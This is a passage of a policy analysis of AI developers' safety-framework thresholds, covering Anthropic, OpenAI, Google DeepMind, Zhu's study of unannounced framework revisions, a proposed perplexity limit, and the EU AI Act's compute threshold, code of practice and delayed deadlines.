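The review came out on 5 November together with a broader study. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and the team tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges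 from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and including models from other labs lowers it to 1.4.

These figures don't settle whether Anthropic met its own definition. METR compared the current pace of progress with that of March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy's definition compares it with how fast progress would be now without AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, progress without AI would be running at about 1.2 times the old rate. The current pace would then be about 1.7 times what it would be without AI, which is short of two. But AI already helped somewhat during the earlier period, so the baseline without AI might be lower and the ratio higher. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the study and the policy and concluded that Anthropic appeared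 to have crossed the threshold already.

Anthropic changed its position on the threshold between drafts of the prospectus for its planned share offering, which Zinner (2026) compared in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. In the original of 26 October, the company stated that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. In an amendment on 2 November, it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in the next, on 10 November, it said that it had done so. It based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models" and on how fast its work was advancing overall, not on anything it had seen in current models.

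In a technical report published the day before, Anthropic had said that it did not consider its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. But together they leave it unclear what Anthropic must do, because the duties to delay and to seek outside review apply to "highly capable" models, and Anthropic has declared a threshold met without naming a model that meets it. In the filing, the company says it is still "evaluating the implications".

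There is a good case for acting on expectations, because benchmarks measure research that has already happened, and a company that waits for them may learn of an acceleration only after it is well under way. Anthropic admits in its filing that this has happened to it before. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence the November finding is based on.

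The finding gives some support to Karnofsky's argument that the old pause duty discouraged Anthropic from concluding that it had met a threshold. Once Anthropic had dropped that duty, it could use a forecast to announce that it had met a serious threshold. But investors can also sue a company if its prospectus leaves out important facts, and METR had just published its own finding of a doubling. Either the legal risk or METR's publication could have led Anthropic to be just as candid under the old policy.

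Anthropic had already started its main plans for the threshold before declaring it met, so the threshold had little left to trigger as a restraint. The company had launched its security research projects by April and met its red-teaming goal in October. Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December and still listed version 3.4 as current.

### The delay announced on 30 November

Twenty days after the filing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It would use the time to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue.

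The timing suggests a link with the threshold, and the delay's purpose matches what the policy says Anthropic should work on once it has met the threshold. But the policy required a delay only if one of the competitor scenarios applied, and Amodei presents the company's steps as voluntary moves towards principles he wants in legislation. In September, two months before the finding, he had already called on the industry to slow down. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the METR result alongside existing pressure for restraint. Anthropic might well have delayed training without any threshold.

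The delay is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a disadvantage for the sake of safety, but weak evidence that its thresholds make it do so. The difference matters to rivals and governments because a company that stops under a published rule gives them some idea of when it will stop again, whereas a voluntary delay depends on what its leaders think at the time.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The pause looks more like the 2023 policy than anything in version 3.4 does, because it makes a release wait for a safeguard. But Anthropic decides when the filters are good enough, and it can lift the pause without amending its policy.

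## OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others: what changed between versions

Anthropic's remaining duties to delay depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI had added a competitor clause to its own framework ten months earlier, in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added a similar provision that September. Both companies changed other commitments in the same revisions and left many of those changes out of their announcements. Zhu's September 2026 study measured how often such omissions occur across the industry.

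### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's safety framework, sets two capability thresholds in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI may not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger and needs safeguards even during development.

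The competitor clause allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires in an area if another leading developer builds or releases a High or Critical model there without comparable safeguards. The reason is that OpenAI's own precautions achieve less once a dangerous alternative exists. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information that supports its claim that they are stronger.

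OpenAI itself decides whether these conditions hold. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and the board can reverse that decision.

There is a reasonable case for the clause. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a model without safeguards, OpenAI protects few people by refusing the same help and inconveniences security researchers who need it. OpenAI must also announce any change, which gives outsiders a chance to object.

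But the clause drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025). One problem is that small risks add up. Suppose a careless developer's model creates a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and five careful developers add 0.1 percentage points each. If all five then relax their safeguards and each one's contribution rises to 0.5 points, each can truthfully say it added only 0.4 points to a risk already above 10 percent, but together they have added two points. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) similarly warns that measuring risk relative to competitors, as several developers do, could let the whole industry weaken its standards over time.

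OpenAI must stay ahead of the other developer, so its safety standards can't fall below those of the weakest company, but that company's standards still determine how far everyone else may lower theirs. By contrast, the EU responded to problems in the countries that joined in 2004 and 2007 by asking more of later candidates. It could do so because it was not a candidate and gained nothing from easier terms.

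OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. The baseline risk from other companies' models is one of four factors the Safety Advisory Group considers when it judges whether a release's safeguards are good enough. That part of the framework does not include the clause's duty to announce an adjustment. OpenAI could therefore accept somewhat weaker safeguards because similar models are already available, and outsiders might never learn that this influenced the decision.

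The public summary of the clause is also narrower than the clause itself. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the post announcing the new version, OpenAI describes the trigger as a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, but the framework also covers a rival that only develops one. Development is harder for outsiders to check because a laboratory's unreleased models are not public.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from an online forum, finds the second version more sensibly organised than the first but not "much of a commitment", because OpenAI did not say how sure it must be that its safeguards work. In the terms of the external incentives model, the thresholds became more determinate but the required response stayed vague.

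### A Critical model before the Critical safeguards

The 2025 framework did not specify safeguards for Critical models. OpenAI committed to halting further development of such a model until it had specified some, and wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its unreleased model Astra. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. The announcement still linked to the April 2025 framework, which was also the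 latest version in Zhu's collection that September.

OpenAI had only said that it expected to update the framework first, so it broke no firm promise. Its commitment to halt was firmer. OpenAI stopped the work that fell short of its new security rules and continued the work that met them. This satisfied the framework only if the new rules amounted to a Critical standard, and OpenAI was still writing that standard while applying it.

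The slowdown still delayed OpenAI's training and added to its computing costs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools after deciding that the model might be Critical. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

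OpenAI's slowdown is better evidence that a threshold can restrain a developer than Anthropic's training delay in November, because OpenAI tied specific measures to its finding about Astra. But OpenAI also said it slowed down because of a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It had paused some research immediately after that incident, before it reached its conclusion about Astra. OpenAI's account does not separate the effect of the threshold from that of the incident.

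OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework to cover the new safeguards. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI said it was still "working on a framework" for its new training practices. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company isolates, tests and monitors models from training to release.

OpenAI has also had a second framework since May 2026, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) calls the older document the foundation of its approach, but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. Anyone checking OpenAI's promises now needs to read both, along with its posts about newer practices.

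### The number Google DeepMind removed

Google DeepMind's framework includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Under version 2.0, from February 2025, a model reached this threshold if it "can or has been used" to make AI progress substantially faster, "e.g. 2x", than in 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0, from September 2025, refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". According to Zhu, DeepMind's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

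The revision removed the figure and the baseline years. It also removed the word "can", so the threshold now covers only acceleration that has already happened, not a model that could cause it. Anthropic made the opposite change in April 2026, when it allowed itself to declare its own threshold met based on what it expected.

Under Zhu's coding rules, removing "2x" might not count as a material change on its own, because "e.g." marks it as an illustration. Removing the baseline does count, and may matter more. Suppose AI progress ran at one unit a year from 2020 to 2024 and two units a year in 2025 and 2026. The later pace is double the old baseline. But if "historical rates" now means the average of all seven years, the baseline is about 1.3 units and a doubling requires about 2.6. Each fast year raises the baseline, so progress could speed up for a long time without looking unusual by historical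 standards.

DeepMind could reasonably argue that AI progress has no agreed unit, and that a precise figure is misleading if nobody can measure it. Anthropic needed two revisions in 2026 to explain what its doubling meant. But a company can replace a poor number with a better one. OpenAI kept both a number and a baseline in its Critical threshold for self-improvement. A model meets the threshold if it causes a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. A model also meets it by being a superhuman research scientist, which is much harder to judge.

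Other developers have also removed numerical thresholds. xAI, which makes the Grok models, used to require a dishonesty rate below 50 percent on MASK, a test of whether models lie. That standard was lax, but anyone could check whether a model met it. In June 2026 xAI replaced it with general criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The South Korean company Naver used to test its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. It dropped the sixfold trigger in July 2026, though it announced the change in a press release.

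Version 3.0 of DeepMind's framework loosened other commitments. DeepMind replaced the three councils it had named to oversee decisions with an "appropriate governance function". It had said it would update its safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is safe enough, but now said only that it "may" do so if necessary. It also began to consider, in its release decisions, how much risk its models add compared with what competitors already offer.

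Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind now each have some form of competitor provision. The provisions work differently, but each makes a company's caution depend partly on its competitors' caution, and none of the companies controls the result.

DeepMind's latest version in Zhu's collection, 3.1 from April 2026, partly reversed earlier changes. It strengthened ten commitments, weakened six and added eleven. Zhu does not report that it restored the old figure for AI research.

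### How Zhu measured silent revision

Zhu collected every available public version of the safety frameworks that twelve developers published after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, and what each developer wrote about its revisions. Seven of the twelve had published at least two versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions and marked each material change using the six-part test described in the first section.

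Zhu then compared each material change with the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, and asked whether someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. If so, Zhu counted the change as announced. If the account named the commitment or its general area but not what had happened to it, the change was partly announced. If the account mentioned neither the commitment nor its general area, the change was silent.

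The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a developer does not announce. The strict rate counts partly announced changes as unannounced, and the lenient rate does not. OpenAI made 42 material changes in its 2025 revision. It announced 18, partly announced 14 and did not announce 10. Its strict rate is therefore (14 + 10) / 42, or 57 percent, and its lenient rate is 10 / 42, or 24 percent.

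OpenAI announced the competitor clause in the eleventh item of a twelve-item changelog, but did not mention that it had dropped a promise to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing. The remaining commitment is to work with outside evaluators if OpenAI thinks a release needs deeper testing and such testing is feasible.

Zhu could calculate the rate for eight revisions.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
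|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
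| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

Long explanations did not help much. Anthropic used more than 14,000 words to explain version 3.0 but fully identified only 28 of 86 material changes. The strict rate was 61 percent for developers that listed their changes item by item and 70 percent for those that described them in prose, but eight revisions are too few to distinguish that difference from chance.

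The exception is a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, and Zhu left those revisions out of the overall rate for this reason. As a check, Zhu traced the revision from 3.0 to 3.1, which made five material changes. The redline showed all five, but with only the changelog and version history, two would have counted as silent on the strict reading.

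The EU could hardly revise its conditions silently, because a candidate country has to know about a new demand before it can meet it. A developer can revise its own framework without outsiders noticing, because the change doesn't require anyone else to act.

### Do developers hide the weaker promises?

Zhu found that 75 percent of traced changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to a less prominent place. This figure excludes the 173 new commitments Zhu counted. If each of those counts as an improvement, weakening falls to just under half of all material changes. Counting them that way is too generous to the developers, since a new promise to publish a report doesn't make up for a lost promise to pause. Still, the 75 percent figure does not show that frameworks became weaker on balance.

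Zhu also coded a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Leaving out those 54 mixed cases lowers the share coded as weakened from 75 to 70 percent.

On the strict reading, developers failed to identify 70 percent of weakenings but only 52 percent of strengthenings. The contrast is widest at DeepMind, which did not fully announce any of the 17 weakenings in version 3.0 or the six in version 3.1, but announced eight of the ten strengthenings in version 3.1.

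On the lenient reading, 33 percent of weakenings and 30 percent of strengthenings are silent, so the contrast almost disappears. Developers therefore mention the general area of a change about equally often in both cases, but they tend not to say when a commitment became weaker. For example, a reader might learn that a company has revised its security requirements but have to compare the two texts to find out that it relaxed them.

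Zhu considers two explanations for why changelogs omit weakenings more often than other changes. People who write changelogs may record the changes they had in mind and overlook the rest, as tends to happen in large organisations where no one knows about every change. That would explain omissions in general, but not the difference. The other explanation, which fits the pattern better, is that organisations advertise what makes them look good. Zhu does not claim that anyone meant to conceal anything, and points out that the writers may just be enthusiastic about the new measures.

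The statistical evidence for the contrast is moderate. Zhu's test treats every change as independent, although changes in the same revision usually have the same authors. Seven of the eight revisions show the contrast. If each revision were equally likely to show the contrast or not, at least seven would show it only about 3.5 percent of the time. But in some of the seven the gap is tiny, and OpenAI's revision contains only two strengthenings.

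### How much weight the figures can bear

Zhu was the only human coder. A Claude model produced the first set of codes, Zhu reviewed part of it, and the reliability checks used other runs and models from the same family. Anthropic makes Claude, so the models coded their own developer's documents as well as its rivals'. Anthropic's two revisions have strict rates of 56 and 67 percent, close to the average, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. Human coders, or models from another company, would have been a better check.

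The coders agreed well on which changes were material and whether they weakened a commitment. They agreed much less on whether a developer had announced a change fully or only partly, and for two second coders, agreement was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Their codes give strict rates of 52 and 55 percent for the sample they checked, compared with 58 percent under Zhu's codes. The lenient rate is less stable. It fell from 53 to 30 percent when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent.

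The pooled rate also depends on which revisions it includes. Anthropic's two large rewrites account for 42 percent of the changes. None come from xAI, which published no description of any of its four revisions, so Zhu had nothing to compare them with. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71 percent and the lenient rate to 43 percent. Including Anthropic's redlined revisions would lower both rates.

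The rate also depends on the unit of counting. If a developer makes five changes to one section of a framework and announces only one, the other four count as unannounced. When Zhu counted whole sections instead, and treated a section as announced if any change in it was, the strict rate fell to 49 percent.

Nobody has calculated the same rate for another industry, so 64 percent may be normal for company policies. Companies seldom describe every edit to their terms of service, for example. But a safety framework is supposed to let outsiders predict what a company will do with a dangerous model, and 64 percent is high for that purpose.

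California's law requiring large developers to justify material changes took effect in January 2026. The rate was 60 percent for the three revisions before that date and 67 percent for the five after it. The law has brought no visible improvement so far, but eight revisions are too few to show that it has failed.

Companies do not record every change in a changelog. In March 2025 Meta replaced the file containing its framework without changing the version number, so two copies labelled "version 1.1" may contain different commitments. The old text covered models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, while the new text covered only those that exceed them.

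A fully public change can also matter a great deal. In April 2026, Meta changed its rule for high-risk models from not releasing them to releasing them with safeguards, and said so plainly in its changelog. Zhu's rate does not measure how much protection outsiders lose from a change like this, because it measures only whether they can see it.

### Scores for frameworks that no longer exist

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks as they stood in 2025. They used 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it makes decisions. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from measures that at least one rival had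 already adopted.

Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept. Many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. Stelling and colleagues assessed written commitments, not conduct, and acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it has committed to in writing.

Stelling and colleagues also compared versions where they could, for xAI and Google DeepMind, and found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification. They had already noticed that DeepMind had dropped its figure for AI research. Zhu lists examples of weakened commitments, some of them from this comparison. In one, xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues stress that without a changelog and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat. xAI published no explanation of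 its changes, and DeepMind published one that did not identify the dropped figure.

Half of the twelve scores are now out of date, because Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI published new versions of their policies in 2026. Anthropic ranked first for a policy that still contained the duty to pause.

### A limit measured in perplexity

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested a yardstick from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki: perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

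A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gives the three tokens that actually come next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric average is 1/4 and the perplexity, its inverse, is 4. The average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so models could not go below a perplexity limit without further safeguards.

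The proposal addresses a weakness in existing thresholds. A developer can calculate perplexity quickly on any text, without asking experts whether progress is "substantially" faster or estimating how research would have gone without AI. A shared limit would also replace one-sided competitor clauses with a rule for all developers.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that relying on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

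The last point is serious because, as Bengio and colleagues report, improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training. In that first stage, a model mainly learns to predict text. If the limit were a perplexity of 6, a developer could stop the initial training at 6.1 and then use reinforcement learning to teach the model to carry out cyberattacks, making it far more dangerous without crossing the limit.

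Even the way a model divides text into tokens can change its perplexity. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with 600 bits of total uncertainty. One divides the passage into 200 tokens, which gives three bits per token and a perplexity of 8. The other uses 150 longer tokens, which gives four bits per token and a perplexity of 16. A developer close to the limit could therefore move away from it by using longer tokens. Measuring uncertainty per character would solve this problem, but developers would still need to agree on which text to use, and a model does better on text it has seen in training.

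The choice of measure already matters for AI research. A laboratory that made progress exactly twice as fast as in 2024 would probably have crossed DeepMind's old threshold. It would meet Anthropic's only if progress without AI would be no faster than in 2024. It would be less than halfway to the fivefold speed that OpenAI's Critical threshold requires.

A developer can therefore move a threshold by changing the test, the baseline or the unit without changing the agreed number. Zhu's method would detect this only if the developer's original framework specified those details.

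## The EU AI Act: a compute threshold, a code of practice and later deadlines

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets a threshold based on the amount of computation used to train a model, which a developer can estimate before training begins. Developers of models above the threshold have extra safety duties, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. The Commission can change the threshold but has so far not done so. However, the EU did postpone the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, in an amendment that took effect six days before the first of those rules were due to apply.

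### How the Act picks out the riskiest models

The extra duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because these are hard to judge in advance, the Act uses training compute as a proxy. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

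The definition is relative to the best models and moves as they improve, while the compute threshold stays where lawmakers set it in 2023. Much of the later argument comes from this mismatch.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. It can contest the presumption of systemic risk, but it must prove that its model's specific characteristics exceptionally mean it poses no such risk. If its arguments are too weak, the Commission rejects them and the duties apply, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page.

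The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria are in an annex to the Act, and the Commission notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. A study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre proposed the number of people who use a model as another indicator, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

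Developers in this class must test their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. If they don't, the Commission can restrict access to the market and fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

### One model above the line and one below

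*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, estimates training compute as six times the number of active parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens of text processed in training. The factor is six because, for each token, each active parameter takes about two operations to make a prediction and four to learn from it.

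Suppose two developers each train a model with 100 billion active parameters. The first uses 16 trillion tokens, which requires 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.6 × 10¹³ = 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the Act's threshold of 10²⁵. The second uses 17 trillion tokens, which requires 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just above it.

The second developer must notify the Commission and take on the duties for systemic risk. Erben and colleagues estimate that it would know it was going to cross the threshold one to three weeks before the main training run, so the Commission may hear about the model before anyone can test it. The first developer has only the duties that apply to all general-purpose models, such as having a policy to comply with EU copyright law, unless the Commission designates its model as posing systemic risk. Yet training on 6 percent more text is unlikely to make the second model much more dangerous than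 the first.

The counting method could also change whether a model crosses the threshold. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, while a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. The same correction would put the smaller of the two models discussed above over the threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest allowing a margin of error for this reason.

The definition of training compute matters more. Suppose the first developer had used a model of the same size to generate 10 trillion tokens of practice text and kept only the best tenth for training. Generating the text would have taken another 2 × 10²⁴ operations, since it needs only the two prediction steps. If the definition includes this work, the model is above the threshold, at 1.16 × 10²⁵. If it excludes the work, the model stays below. The Commission could therefore change which models exceed the threshold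 by redefining training compute, without changing the threshold itself.

### The pressure to raise the number

Under the Act, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient. It does this through a delegated act, so no new law is needed. This is itself a conditional commitment, but it is vague because Article 51 sets no review date and no measure of when the threshold has become outdated. The Commission decides whether the condition has been met.

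Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) report in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* that France asked for an update to the threshold in January 2025 and wanted it in place by that August, when the duties began to apply. In July the experts who had led drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice said they had written it for about 5 to 15 developers. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the Commission planned to brief the member states that September.

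Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold tenfold, to 10²⁶, and reviewing it twice a year. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and governments had urged one. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has the 10²⁵ threshold.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its aim. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation, and Erben and colleagues cite the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as recent examples. The threshold should therefore fall if the aim is to catch every model with a given dangerous ability. If the aim is to catch only the most advanced models, it should rise, because developers keep using more computation. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities supports this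 second aim.

Compute spent outside the main training run creates a different problem. Bengio and colleagues report that, besides further training, developers now improve their models by letting them use more computing power while they answer. The compute used to answer users after release does not count towards a training total. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ greatly in what they can do, and no single training-compute threshold will sort them correctly. This is a reason to rely more on capability tests and on the Commission's power to designate models, whether the threshold rises or falls.

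Even a tenfold increase in the threshold would soon be outdated. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, the compute used to train the largest models would grow tenfold in 17 to 20 months, leaving the new threshold as far behind them as the old one was before the increase. Erben and colleagues therefore also suggest tying the threshold to the largest known training runs, for example by keeping it at a tenth of their size. Developers would know the rule in advance, but not the exact threshold.

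Raising the threshold would require less of developers, since their duties would start with a larger model. Developers of models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ floating-point operations would benefit, and Llama 3.1 405B would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk. France and Germany pushed for the change to ease the burden on their own companies, which is a weaker reason than technical progress because it is unrelated to risk. A company that had already built a testing programme for a model in this range would lose part of its advantage over one that had not.

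The public would also lose some protection if the threshold rose to 10²⁶ operations, although the Commission could still designate a dangerous model below it. The developer of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations currently has to show that the model is safe enough to escape the duties. Under the higher threshold, the Commission would have to show why the duties should apply.

There is still a practical case for a higher threshold. The Commission's evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is more than three people per model if the rules cover ten models, but about one for every three models if they cover a hundred. The code's lead drafters had asked for 100 people in the AI safety unit alone. However, forecasts of how many models would cross the threshold were very uncertain. Those in the study ranged from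 25 to 2,007 for dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and Bertuzzi's April 2026 report gave a forecast of only "tens" more in the following months.

### A code that checks companies against their own frameworks

A developer whose model is above the compute threshold can use the EU's code of practice to show that it meets its duties. The code is voluntary, and its safety chapter asks each signatory to write a safety framework. Under the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the signatory must divide each main risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier beyond the model's current abilities. The signatory also states which safeguards each tier needs and how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. It may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a safety margin.

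The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, therefore checks a developer largely against conditions that the developer wrote. If a company's framework requires its strongest safeguards once one novice in ten could complete a dangerous task with the model's help, the AI Office will start from that threshold. If the company changes the figure to one in five, the AI Office will start from the new figure instead.

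The code limits this freedom by requiring a framework to be at least "state-of-the-art" and the developer to justify its tiers. The Act's duties also apply whatever the framework contains, so the AI Office can object that a new tier leaves too much risk. But the office then has to show that the tier is inadequate, which is harder than pointing to a figure the company has missed. And if several leading developers loosen their frameworks together, each can cite the others as evidence of the state of the art.

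The rules on updates are fairly precise:

- Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that describes how and why the framework has changed.
- The developer must reassess its framework every 12 months after a model goes on the market, or sooner if it has reason to think that the framework or its own compliance has become inadequate.
- The reassessment must list any cases in which the developer did not follow the framework, with reasons, and plan remedies where it might happen again.
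- The AI Office must get access to the unredacted text within five business days of the developer confirming an update.

These rules give the AI Office much more information than the public gets. As Zhu points out, the code doesn't require the changelog to identify every changed commitment, and developers' own accounts often leave out material changes. The AI Office can compare the full old and new texts itself if it has the staff, but outsiders sometimes can't. For example, the changelog of Anthropic's separate framework for legal compliance describes four versions, but the company has withdrawn the three earlier texts from the site where it publishes the framework.

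A developer can update its framework without prior approval from the AI Office. It must confirm its first framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, but the rules on later updates contain no waiting period. A developer could adopt a looser tier and release a model a day later, before the AI Office had seen the new text. It would still have to prepare a report explaining why the model's risks were acceptable.

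The code has its own version of a competitor clause. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. This is reasonable, because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one that is already free. But a single release by another company can lift a signatory's security duties under the code, and neither the signatory nor the AI Office controls when that happens.

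Some of the code's meaning became clearer only after enforcement had begun. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets the part of the code on who inside a company is responsible for risk and adds a detailed checklist. Companies that were unsure what to do will probably welcome this, but any that had settled on a more lenient reading may now have more to do, even though the code's wording hasn't changed.

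The Commission started enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on the date it had announced. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. It is easy for a regulator to request information and ask questions, so these steps are only modest evidence that it would fine a company or block a model.

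### The digital omnibus

The Act's high-risk rules cover AI systems used for purposes such as hiring, education and border control, and AI built into products such as medical devices. Companies that sell these systems must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules in a package known as the digital omnibus, as Gowling WLG's *EU Commission Proposes Major Changes To EU AI Act* (2025) describes.

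Under the Commission's proposal, the rules would apply after a transition period that began once the Commission confirmed that enough technical standards and other support were available, and no later than a fixed date. Parliament and the member states dropped this mechanism. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the final law sets fixed dates, which are the latest that the proposal would have allowed.

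| Duty | Original start | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | When support is ready, at most 16 months late | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | When support is ready, at most 12 months late | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | Six months' grace | 2 December 2026 |

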